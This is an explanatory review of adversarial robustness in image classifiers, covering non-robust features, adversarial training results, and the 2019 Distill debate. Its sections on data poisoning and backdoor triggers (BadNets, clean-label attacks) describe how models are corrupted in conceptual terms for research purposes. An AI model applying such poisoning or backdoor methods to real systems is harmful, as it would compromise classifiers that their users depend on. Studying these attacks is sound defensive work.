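# Do stable, human-interpretable features protect classifiers from poisoned data and adversarial inputs?

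## What stable features are and how classifiers are attacked

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs or emails into spam and ordinary mail. Most classifiers now learn to do this from labelled examples, and researchers have known for more than a decade how to deliberately make them fail. An attacker can change how a photograph is classified by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Attackers who can tamper with the training data can also corrupt the model before anyone uses it.

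One proposed remedy is to make classifiers rely on features that are hard to change without anyone noticing. Nobody can remove the ears and whiskers from a photograph of a cat without visibly changing the picture. The photograph also contains faint pixel patterns that correlate with the label "cat", and these are easy to erase or reverse. A classifier that relied on the ears and whiskers should be harder to fool, and people could check what it was relying on. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what counts as a feature and what the attacker is allowed to do.

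### Features and what training does with them

The definitions in general use come from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A feature, in their sense, is any function f that takes an input x and returns a number. How furry the animal in a picture looks is a feature. So is some weighted sum of four hundred pixels that nobody could put a name to. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds everything up with a constant b, and takes the sign of the total:

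C(x) = sign(b + w₁·f₁(x) + w₂·f₂(x) + …)

A deep network has the same form at its end: the earlier layers compute the features and the last layer weighs them.

Ilyas and colleagues scale every feature to an average of zero and a variance of one, then measure its usefulness by its average agreement with the label, E[y·f(x)], where E is the average over the data. The product y·f(x) is positive when the feature points to the right class and negative when it points to the wrong one, so a feature is useful if its average agreement is above zero. If a feature takes only the values +1 and −1, an average agreement of 0.9 means it points to the right class 95% of the time.

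Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make a loss, a measure of error, as small as possible. The simplest loss is the negative of the average of y times the classifier's total score. Each feature lowers this loss by its weight times its agreement, so any feature with positive agreement can help reduce it. The formula doesn't take into account whether a person could recognise the feature or whether it would survive tampering, so it doesn't favour ears over any other pattern that predicts as well.

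Robustness needs a second average. Let Δ be the set of changes, or perturbations, that an attacker may make to an input. The quantity of interest is then

E[ min over δ in Δ of y·f(x + δ) ]

which is the agreement that remains after the worst allowed change. The minimum sits inside the average, so the attacker picks a fresh δ for every input. A robust feature keeps this second number above zero. A useful non-robust feature has a positive first number and a negative second one: it predicts the label on normal data, and an allowed perturbation can turn it into evidence for the wrong class.

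Two invented features of cat pictures illustrate the difference. Ear shape has an agreement of 0.9, which falls to 0.8 under attack. A faint texture has an agreement of 0.3, which falls to −0.4. If both features take only the values +1 and −1, ear shape goes from being right 95% of the time to 90%, and the texture from 65% to 30%. If each has a weight of 1 and one perturbation can cause both drops at once, the average score in favour of the right class falls from 1.2 to 0.4, which is still positive. Adding two more textures like the first raises the score on clean data to 1.8, which is why ordinary training uses them. Under attack, however, the score becomes 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the classifier favours the wrong class on average.

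*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already shown an extreme case of this in a small mathematical model. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The model also has d weak features, each of them random noise with a variance of 1 and a mean shifted a tiny distance η towards the label. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the right class about 51% of the time. Their average predicts it 99.9% of the time, because averaging cancels most of the noise but keeps the shift. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the mean of each weak feature to the wrong side, which cuts the accuracy of the average to 0.1%. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so this attack can't change its sign, and its accuracy stays at 95%.

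Weighting the features differently does not avoid this. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in their model, any classifier with 99% accuracy on untouched inputs has at most 19% accuracy under attack. Researchers still use the model's pattern of a few strong signals among many faint ones. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) builds synthetic data on this pattern to study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

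The formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature is broader than it looks. Ilyas and colleagues concede that adding a fragile feature that predicts nothing to a robust one gives a sum that fits the definition, even with no hidden pattern in the data. They answer that if all non-robust features were of this kind, the classifiers in their experiments, which learned from training sets holding only robust or only non-robust features, could not have worked as they did. A bigger problem for security is that some adversarial examples make no direct use of non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these examples "adversarial bugs", and Ilyas and colleagues had also allowed for them. A classifier that used no non-robust features might therefore still be vulnerable.

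### Norms and budgets

Everything above depends on Δ, because a feature is robust only against a stated set of changes. Researchers usually describe this set by a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a budget ε, which is the largest size the attacker may use.

Under the ℓ∞ norm ("L-infinity"), the size of a change is the largest change to any single number in the input. Image files commonly store each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. The attacker may change all 3,072 numbers at once, raising some and lowering others, which makes it possible to overturn thousands of faint features together.

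The ℓ2 norm instead measures the straight-line length of the whole change. The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, on a scale where 1 is the full range of a colour value. An attacker can change a few pixels a lot or all of them slightly. Spread evenly, the budget allows a change of about 2.3 steps per value, which makes it the milder threat. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended classifiers, adopted both budgets, along with 4/255 for the larger photographs of the ImageNet collection. Changes this small should leave the true label the same. Large budgets make the test meaningless, because an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half of its range can turn any picture into uniform grey, as *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) pointed out.

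Norms are convenient, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) applies them to recent models that take in both images and text. But Croce and colleagues call resistance to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient, and real attackers don't have to stay within a norm budget. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation.

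### Attacks at test time

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly at test time so that the classifier gets it wrong. The attacker can't change the model or its training data. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the whole model, while in a black-box attack they can only send inputs and read the answers. Keeping a model secret gives limited protection, because perturbations made against one model often work on another. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this happens because two models for the same task probably learn similar non-robust features.

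Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy counts an input only if the classifier gets it right under every perturbation within the budget. Computing robust accuracy exactly is infeasible for large networks, so researchers attack the classifier and count the inputs it still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, which is misleadingly high if the attack is weak. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, to make scores comparable. Certified methods prove a lower bound, which is often far below the true value.

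A defence can defeat a fixed battery of attacks and no others, so researchers call for adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is complete, knowing how it works and restricted only by the agreed threat model (the attacker's goals, knowledge and powers). In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, even though the defenders had tried to test them adaptively. They found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

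*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends an easy check, which is to test the model at increasing attack budgets. The attack should succeed more often as the budget grows, and accuracy should fall to the level of guessing at very large budgets. If it doesn't, a faulty attack is a more likely explanation than a robust model.

### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence builds the attack into the learning. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a problem with two opposed parts:

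min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's weights and L for the loss. The inner part finds, for each training input, the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed inputs. In practice the inner search is approximate. It takes a few steps up the slope of the loss and brings the result back inside the budget after each one. In the invented example, ear shape now enters the loss at 0.8 and the faint texture at −0.4, so putting weight on the texture, which lowered the loss under ordinary training, now raises it.

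In the small model of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training closes the gap between clean and attacked accuracy. A linear classifier with ordinary training gets above 99% on clean inputs and below 1% under attack. With adversarial training, the same classifier relies on the strong feature and gets 95% on both. Adversarial training has worked less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% clean accuracy in 2017 and 45.8% under their strongest attack, while ordinary training of a similar network gave 95.2% clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed the 98 adversarially trained models that RobustBench lists for the same data and budget, published between 2018 and 2024. They average 87.5% clean and 53.4% robust accuracy. The most robust model reaches 93.6% and 75.28%, so under attack it is still wrong on about a quarter of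 the test images.

In Bunzel's figures, the 98 models have clean accuracy 7.6 points lower on average than ordinary models of the same or a closely related design, and the most robust of them is 5.9 points below the best ordinary model of any design. However, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when there was very little training data. Sources disagree about whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable on full-sized image collections. NIST calls the trade-off inherent. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that it is not intrinsic to image classification, because differently labelled images in the standard collections are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, and attributes the trade-off to current training methods. The model of Tsipras and colleagues cannot settle the question because it assumes that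 the one robust feature is wrong 5% of the time, and Bunzel's figures cannot settle it because they cover only the methods tried so far.

### Attacks on the training data

In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data a model trains on. Availability poisoning makes the model useless by lowering its accuracy on all clean inputs. NIST gives an early example from spam filtering, in which attackers sent spam full of words common in legitimate mail, and filters that trained on it began to block real messages.

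For image classifiers, the usual version is subtler and is called a "delusive attack" or "unlearnable examples". *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a game. The attacker receives a clean training set and may change each input within a budget ε, but must leave the correct labels alone. The defender then trains on the altered data. The attacker's score is the defender's error on untouched test data, so a successful attack lowers clean accuracy. Faint features are the natural target, because a small budget is enough to make them indicate the wrong class or to exaggerate them until the classifier relies on little else. A developer will usually notice the poor accuracy, but repairing the data is harder because the labels are correct, and if the attacker has changed every example, discarding the altered ones leaves nothing to train on.

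A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built the first ones in *BadNets* (2017). Their classifier of US street signs mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when the stop signs had a sticker on them, such as a yellow Post-it note, but its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than one percentage point. Retraining did not reliably remove the backdoor. After they adapted the network to Swedish signs, the trigger still cut accuracy by 25% on average.

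In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants an association during training and later puts the trigger into an input. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual form, in which the attacker adds the trigger to a small fraction of the training set, typically around 1%, and changes the labels of those examples to a class they choose. In the clean-label variant the attacker cannot control the labels, which makes the attack harder to mount and more realistic. A successful attack should have a high attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's class. It should also leave clean accuracy unchanged, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also requires, so that a buyer who tests the model on held-out data sees nothing wrong.

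Khaddaj and colleagues argue that the trigger in a poisoned training set is just another feature, and that it can't be distinguished from the natural ones without assumptions about the data. This complicates the case for stable features. The trigger predicts the attacker's label very well, and a trigger such as a bold sticker is also easy to recognise and hard to hide with small changes to the pixels.

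### Robust, recognisable, constant

"Stable feature" is a loose term for any feature that keeps its meaning under tampering, and it tends to conflate three properties. Robustness is the formal property, defined relative to a set of perturbations. Interpretability means that a person can recognise and name the feature. Constancy across settings means that the feature still predicts the label when conditions change, such as from one camera to another or from clear weather to fog.

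Tsipras and colleagues give a reason why robust features are often interpretable. People overlook small changes to pixels, so training a classifier to overlook them too should push it towards the things that people see. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) goes further and informally describes robust features as those that stay recognisable after a small perturbation. But the formal definition doesn't refer to a human observer, and a feature can be interpretable without being robust. Khaddaj and colleagues cite work on CIFAR-10 in which adding antlers to pictures of other animals made classifiers more likely to classify them as deer. Antlers are easy for people to recognise, but they are not robust if an attacker can paste things into a picture.

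Constancy under natural corruptions such as fog and blur is different from robustness to adversarial attacks. According to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), adversarial perturbations are mostly fine, meaningless noise, while fog and blur alter the structure of the whole image, and researchers still poorly understand which features survive fog and blur. The two are also measured differently. For natural corruptions, RobustBench averages accuracy over types and severities, with no attacker choosing the worst case. A good score against adversarial perturbations of size 8/255 is weak evidence that a classifier can handle fog, and vice versa.

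The claim that stable, recognisable features protect a classifier therefore raises three questions, which may have different answers. Does a classifier that relies on such features resist adversarial inputs, including attacks designed specifically against it? Does it resist poisoned training data, whether the poison lowers overall accuracy or plants a trigger? Can the tools that reveal which features a model uses detect an attack that has already taken place?

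## Training sets that hold only robust or only non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether photographs contain useful non-robust features and whether classifiers depend on them. They could not delete these features from the images directly, because nobody has a list of them. Instead, they used trained networks to edit the training images and then trained new classifiers on the edited images in the ordinary way. If such a classifier behaves differently from one trained on the originals, the cause must lie in the images, since nothing else has changed.

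Ilyas and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to useful non-robust features. Many researchers in 2019 instead regarded these examples as accidents, caused by the huge number of dimensions in an image or by overfitting to a limited training set, that better models would eventually avoid. To test their explanation, Ilyas and colleagues built two kinds of training set, working mainly with CIFAR-10.

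### Images rebuilt from a robust model's features

One kind is meant to hold only robust features. To make it, Ilyas and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Write g(x) for the list of numbers, one per feature, that reaches the last layer of this network. For every training image x with label y, they did the following:

1. They drew another training image x₀ at random, ignoring the label y.
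2. They adjusted the pixels of x₀ over 1,000 small steps to make its list of numbers match that of x, which means making the distance ‖g(x₀) − g(x)‖₂ as small as possible.
3. They stored the adjusted image with the label y.

Suppose x shows a frog and x₀ a truck. The adjusted image matches the frog in the features the robust model uses, and its other features come from the truck. Across the whole set, these other features don't correlate with the class labels, because the starting images were random. If the procedure had started from the frog image, all the frog's non-robust features would still be there. The method assumes that adjusting the robust model's features doesn't change the others. Ilyas and colleagues couldn't check this directly, because they had no access to the features the robust model doesn't use.

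They then trained an ordinary classifier on the rebuilt images and tested it on the original test photographs. As a control, they repeated the experiment with images rebuilt to match the features of a normally trained network. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for ℓ2 attacks of two sizes.

| How the classifier was trained | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
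|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training on the original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training on images rebuilt from the robust model | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training on images rebuilt from the normal model (control) | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Both classifiers in the last two rows had ordinary training on rebuilt images, but only the one whose images came from the robust model resists attack, so rebuilding alone can't explain the resistance. To check that the result wasn't due to a weak attack, Ilyas and colleagues ran a standard gradient attack for up to 2,500 steps and tried a different attack loss. Accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points. Classifiers with other architectures gave the same results, so the images probably don't just encode the weights of the network that produced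 them.

Still, a robust accuracy of 21.85% is far below the 70.90% of the model whose features the images are supposed to contain. A further test at the smaller budget helps explain the gap. The classifier's robust accuracy was 77.33% on the rebuilt images it had trained on, 62.49% on rebuilt test images, and 48.27% on ordinary test images. The first drop, of about 15 points, is the usual gap between training and test data, and the second, of about 14, comes from the difference between rebuilt and real images. The second drop probably occurs because the rebuilt set doesn't encourage a classifier to use fragile patterns but doesn't teach it to ignore them either, whereas adversarial training directly penalises sensitivity to them.

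The rebuilt set shows that changing only the training data can give a classifier some robustness under ordinary training. Adversarial training is still needed, because the images were made using an adversarially trained model.

### Images that look mislabelled

The other kind of training set is meant to make only non-robust features useful. To build it, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier, chose a wrong class for each training image, and changed the image within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 so that the classifier would assign it to that class. They then labeled each changed image with the wrong class. To a person, the set looks like normal photographs with wrong labels.

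They made two versions of the training set. In the random-label set, they drew each image's new class at random. In the fixed-shift set, they changed each image's class to the next one on the list, so all cats became "deer" and all dogs became "frogs". They trained new classifiers on each set and tested them on unaltered photographs with the true labels.

The classifier trained on the random-label set got 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs right, and the one trained on the fixed-shift set got 43.7%. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the real data gave 95.3%. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs sorted into nine broad animal classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for real data. The CIFAR-10 classifiers also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers collected, scoring 55% with random labels and 44% with the fixed shift.

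The fixed-shift result is harder to explain away. In that training set, every picture of a cat is labelled "deer", so a classifier that learned from the ears and whiskers would call real cats deer and score close to zero on the real test set. Only the perturbations, which add faint deer patterns to the pictures labelled "deer", could teach it the correct classes. To measure which features the classifier had learned from, Ilyas and colleagues also scored it against the shifted labels. It gave the true class for 43.7% of test photographs and the shifted class for 16.2%.

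They also made a fixed-shift set using an adversarially trained model to compute the perturbations. Perturbations this small can hardly change a robust model's features, so they added few useful patterns of the new class to the pictures. A classifier trained on this set learned what a person would have learned from it, such as calling cats deer. It gave the shifted class 65.5% of the time and the true class 5.8% of the time.

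These results show that photographs contain faint patterns that are useful for classification, and that ordinary training picks them up even when visible features contradict them. They don't measure how much a classifier trained on normal data depends on such patterns, because the faint and visible features agree in that data. Ilyas and colleagues also concluded that as long as a model relies on patterns people can't perceive, an explanation of its decisions can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Methods that tidy up an explanation until it looks sensible hide features the model is using. They think that solving this problem has to start with how the model is trained.

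### Transfer between models

If adversarial examples transfer because networks share non-robust features, the networks that share the most features with the attacked one should be the easiest to fool. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on a fixed-shift set made with a ResNet-50. An architecture that scores well on real photographs after this training must be good at learning the patterns that the ResNet-50 uses. They then measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled normally trained networks of the same five architectures. The architectures that had learned most from the fixed-shift set were also the easiest to fool. The same held when an attack counted as a success only if the second network chose the attacker's class.

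The correlation covers only five architectures and could have other causes. An attempt to refute the paper produced stronger evidence.

### The 2019 discussion

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies. The overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), reports that the commenters reproduced many of the experiments and that none of their attempts failed. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, each rebuilt the mislabelled sets independently. After that the argument was mostly about what the results meant.

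Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a problem with the random-label set. For example, suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. Random labels alone would make the feature useless, since half the cats would be labelled "dog", but the perturbation also moves each image slightly towards its new label. The feature drops to 0.9 for a cat labelled "dog" and stays at 1 or rises a little for a cat labelled "cat", and a classifier can learn from the difference. Some of the accuracy might therefore come from robust features.

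Goh measured how much robust features leak into these training sets by training a linear classifier on only ten features from a robust linear model. With the random-label set, the classifier reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test photographs, so robust features do leak into that set. Goh compared this with a total of 88%, but that figure is for Restricted ImageNet. The total for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, which makes the leak look more serious, and the true leak could be larger still because a linear model can find only part of it. With the fixed-shift set, the classifier reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, as one would expect if the robust features there point to the wrong class. This test therefore does not undermine the fixed-shift result.

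Eric Wallace showed in another comment that a classifier can also learn something useful from another model's mistakes on its training data, or from that model's predictions on unrelated images. Mislabelled data can therefore teach a new model even without an adversarial attack. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this in *Discussion and Author Responses* and see the same process at work with and without an attack. If a mediocre model calls a horse on grass a frog because the picture is green, a new model trained on that label learns to link green with frogs, which helps it recognise real frogs. In both cases, the new model learns from the labels features that the old model had found in real data.

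#### What counts as a non-robust feature

Goh's second comment concerns the definition. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) looks at the simplest case, a feature that is a weighted sum of pixels, scaled to a variance of one. For an attacker with an ℓ2 budget ε, the agreement with the label that remains after the worst allowed change is

E[y·f(x)] − ε·‖a‖/s

where a is the list of pixel weights, ‖a‖ is its length and s is the standard deviation of the weighted sum before scaling. The loss is large when the sum hardly varies from one natural image to another, because a small push by the attacker is then large by comparison.

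Goh computed the usefulness and robustness of a standard family of pixel patterns for telling trucks from frogs. The fine-grained patterns were less robust than the coarse ones, but they were also less useful, and no single pattern stood out as both useful and fragile. Such a feature had to be built, either by adding up many weak, fragile patterns, which is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind, or by mixing a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. Suppose the robust feature has an agreement with the label of 0.8 and loses 0.1 under attack, while an unrelated fragile feature has an agreement of zero and loses 10. An equal mix of the two, scaled back to a variance of one, has an agreement of about 0.57 and loses about 7.1. The mix counts as useful and non-robust, although all of its usefulness comes from the robust feature.

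Ilyas and colleagues had conceded this case, and they used the fixed-shift set to defend their account. An attack on the mixed feature would flip only its useless part, leaving the useful part tied to the original class. A new classifier would then associate the useful part with the wrong label and fail on real photographs. The classifiers trained on the fixed-shift set did not fail, so contamination can't be the whole explanation. Goh found this surprising and left finding a definition that separates the two cases as an open problem.

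Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition of non-robust features vacuous. He argues that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all natural data and differs only on inputs that don't occur naturally. Every dataset would then contain non-robust features, so saying that a dataset contains them would tell us nothing about it.

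#### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran's main contribution is a set of adversarial examples that carry no learnable feature. He observed that an ordinary attack tends to add real evidence for the target class. For example, an attack that makes a network classify a dog as a plane may make the picture slightly bluer, since planes usually appear against the sky. He therefore looked for perturbations that fooled one network while ten others, trained separately on the same data, still recognised the true class.

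The new perturbations fooled their target nearly as well as ordinary ones. Within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, they succeeded 98.6% of the time, against 99.6% for the standard attack. But they fooled a freshly trained network in only 0.8% of cases, while the standard attack managed 52.1%. When Nakkiran built a fixed-shift training set from them, the resulting classifier gave the true class for 2.5% of real test photographs and the shifted class for 75.9%. It had learned from the visible animals and found nothing useful in the perturbations. (He added that ordinary perturbations also work as poison if the attacker leaves the correct labels in place.)

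One result in his replication with ordinary perturbations counts against the original paper. At the same ℓ∞ budget, the fixed-shift classifier predicted the true class 23.7% of the time and the shifted class 40.4% of the time, so it relied more on the visible features than on the faint patterns in the perturbations. With ℓ2 perturbations and a budget five times larger than the original, the classifier relied more on the faint patterns, predicting the true class 33.2% of the time and the shifted class 27.3%. The perturbations carried useful information both times, but the preference for it that Ilyas and colleagues reported depends on the kind of attack used to make the training set.

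Nakkiran also invented a task with no fragile features. The pictures are either all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels and wrong labels on 10% of the examples. Pixel values run from about −1 to 1, and a simple rule based on brightness withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of them, but it misclassified almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to bend its decision boundary around individual examples. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the classifier was robust.

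The black and white squares may be the discussion's most informative result on whether stable features protect a classifier. The classifier was fragile even though the only feature worth learning was brightness, which is as robust and recognisable as a feature can be.

In their replies, Engstrom and colleagues accept Nakkiran's results and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from features, or that the dataset is solely to blame. They argue that fixing defects in models won't remove the vulnerability as long as the data contain useful but fragile patterns. They also argue that Nakkiran's examples support their account, because models learn nothing from perturbations that don't transfer, which fits the trend across the five architectures in the transfer experiment. The reply is fair, and it considerably strengthens the link between transfer and shared features,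 because Nakkiran removed the transfer on purpose and the learnable content disappeared with it.

Later work has questioned how separate the two kinds of feature are. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), non-robust features rely on the same patterns as robust ones. The evidence is that a classifier trained on data in which only non-robust features were useful did far better than chance on a test set built to hold only robust features. If that's right, non-robust features may be faint versions of patterns people can see.

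### The same features under other ways of learning

All of these classifiers learned from labelled pictures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* whether the features would still be useful to a network that learns differently. They added three forms of self-supervised learning, in which a network trains without labels on a task built from the images themselves. In contrastive learning, the network learns to recognise when two altered copies come from the same picture; in masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches; and in diffusion modelling, it learns to remove noise.

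Li and colleagues built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, following the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues, and trained networks on each version with all four methods. They then fitted a linear classifier on top of each trained network and tested it. To make the methods comparable, they divided each accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with the original images. They call the result relative usefulness and judge a type of feature by its worst score across the four methods.

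By this measure, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. In the original paper, which used only labelled training, the two had looked about equally useful. The pattern was clearer on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Under labelled training, robust features kept 0.880 of the original accuracy and non-robust features kept 0.645. With a diffusion model, robust features kept 0.861 and non-robust features only 0.141.

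The non-robust features in this comparison came from a network trained with labels, so the test may have favoured labelled training. Li and colleagues therefore also extracted non-robust features from the self-supervised networks. Each set worked best with the method it came from, so every method seems to have its own non-robust features. For example, features from a contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy under contrastive learning and 18.7% under labelled training.

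Adversarial examples followed the same pattern, transferring easily between three different architectures trained with labels but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. The separation isn't complete. When Li and colleagues attacked the contrastive objective, classification accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. When they attacked a simplified version of that objective, accuracy fell to 33.2%, compared with 0.8% under a direct attack on the classification loss.

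Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a method of training and "not real features". The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it agrees with the label on natural data, and a pattern can do that whether or not a diffusion model learns it. Li and colleagues have in effect proposed a stricter meaning of "useful". Their results do undermine the expectation that any two models trained on the same images will share non-robust features, which depends more on the training method than on the architecture.

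#### How robust the rebuilt images make a classifier

Li and colleagues also retested the robust set with AutoAttack, which is more reliable than the single attack used in the original paper. A classifier trained with labels on the rebuilt images had 18.9% accuracy under attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, not far below the 21.85% in the original paper. Its accuracy was 12.4% against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255. Changes of that size can alter an image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.87, so this test is harsher than the one the features were selected for.

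They next built a robust set from a network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. This didn't help. Supervised learning on it gave 3.5% robust accuracy at 4/255, and contrastive learning gave 0.2%. Even on the best robust set they made for this comparison, the worst of the four methods reached only 1.2%.

Even the modest robustness from labelled training depends on data augmentation. When Li and colleagues trained without randomly flipping and cropping the images, ℓ2 robust accuracy fell from 19.5% to 8.2%, while clean accuracy fell only from 81.8% to 77.8%. A training set that contained only robust features should not need augmentation to produce a robust classifier.

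Replication and the check for leakage support the original paper's claim that photographs contain faint, predictive patterns and that ordinary labelled training uses them, at least for the fixed-shift set. The evidence supports only a weak form of the paper's other claim, that robust features in the data are enough to produce a robust classifier. Filtering the images raises robust accuracy from zero to about a fifth under labelled training and has almost no effect under other methods. Li and colleagues infer that part of the vulnerability lies in the model, as Nakkiran's squares had already suggested. One possible source is how a network packs its features into limited space.

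### Robust accuracy now

Training models to withstand attacks has worked much better than filtering their data. On CIFAR-10, with the standard ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255, the RobustBench leaderboard lists 44.04% robust accuracy for the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues and 0.0% for an ordinary model. The current top model has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Bunzel lists 75.28% as the best result, a figure measured with AutoAttack. A stronger attack reduced that model's robust accuracy to 73.10%, so RobustBench now ranks it second.

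*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a slightly higher figure that isn't in the ranking, 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack. The model is a vision transformer, a type of network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. Its 95.76% accuracy on clean images also narrows the gap between robust and ordinary models. By Bunzel's count, the ten most robust models in the ranking average 93.65% on clean images, and the best ordinary model reaches 99.50%.

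Most of the recent progress in robust accuracy has come from more data. Ilyas and colleagues expected robust training to need more data, because a model that doesn't use non-robust features gets less information from each image. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer on CIFAR-10 alone and got 56.9% robust accuracy against a simpler attack than AutoAttack. When 90% of the training images came from an image generator, the same design reached 73.8%, and its clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%.

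This may not continue for long. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with provable robustness, the leading model in the ranking trained on 300 million generated images and used more than 10²¹ operations. Bartoldson and colleagues, who built it, fitted a curve to their results that levels off at about 90% robust accuracy. Reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many, just to sort 32-by-32-pixel images into ten classes.

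## Adversarial vulnerability from features packed into too few dimensions

A network can be easy to fool even if all its features are meaningful, because of how it stores them. Each layer describes an input with a fixed-length list of numbers, and networks often represent more features than the list has entries. The features then share entries, so small changes to many features can affect later layers as much as a large change to one. If this is a common cause of adversarial examples, removing fragile patterns from the data, as Ilyas and colleagues did, can solve only part of the problem.

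### Overlap and interference

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's numbers. Picture an arrow of length one, v, for every feature. The layer stores an input by multiplying each arrow by the strength a of its feature and adding up the results:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

A later layer reads feature 1 by taking the dot product of h with v₁, which gives

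a₁ + a₂(v₂·v₁) + a₃(v₃·v₁) + …

Only a₁ comes from the feature itself. The terms after it are interference, and they vanish if the other arrows are at right angles to v₁. But an m-dimensional space can hold at most m arrows at right angles to each other, so when a layer with m dimensions stores more than m features, some of them must overlap, which is called superposition.

A network can store more features than it has dimensions when the features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any one input. Few features are then present to interfere with each other, and the network can remove the little interference that remains by subtracting a small constant and setting negative results to zero. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped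 the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged like the points of a pentagon.

An attacker can make interference from many features add up. Suppose 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. An ordinary input that contains one of them at full strength shifts the target by 0.1, and the network removes this by subtracting, say, 0.2. The attacker instead raises all 100 features by 0.05. Each adds 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 to the target, for a total of 0.5. After the subtraction, the target's measured strength is still 0.3, although its true strength is zero.

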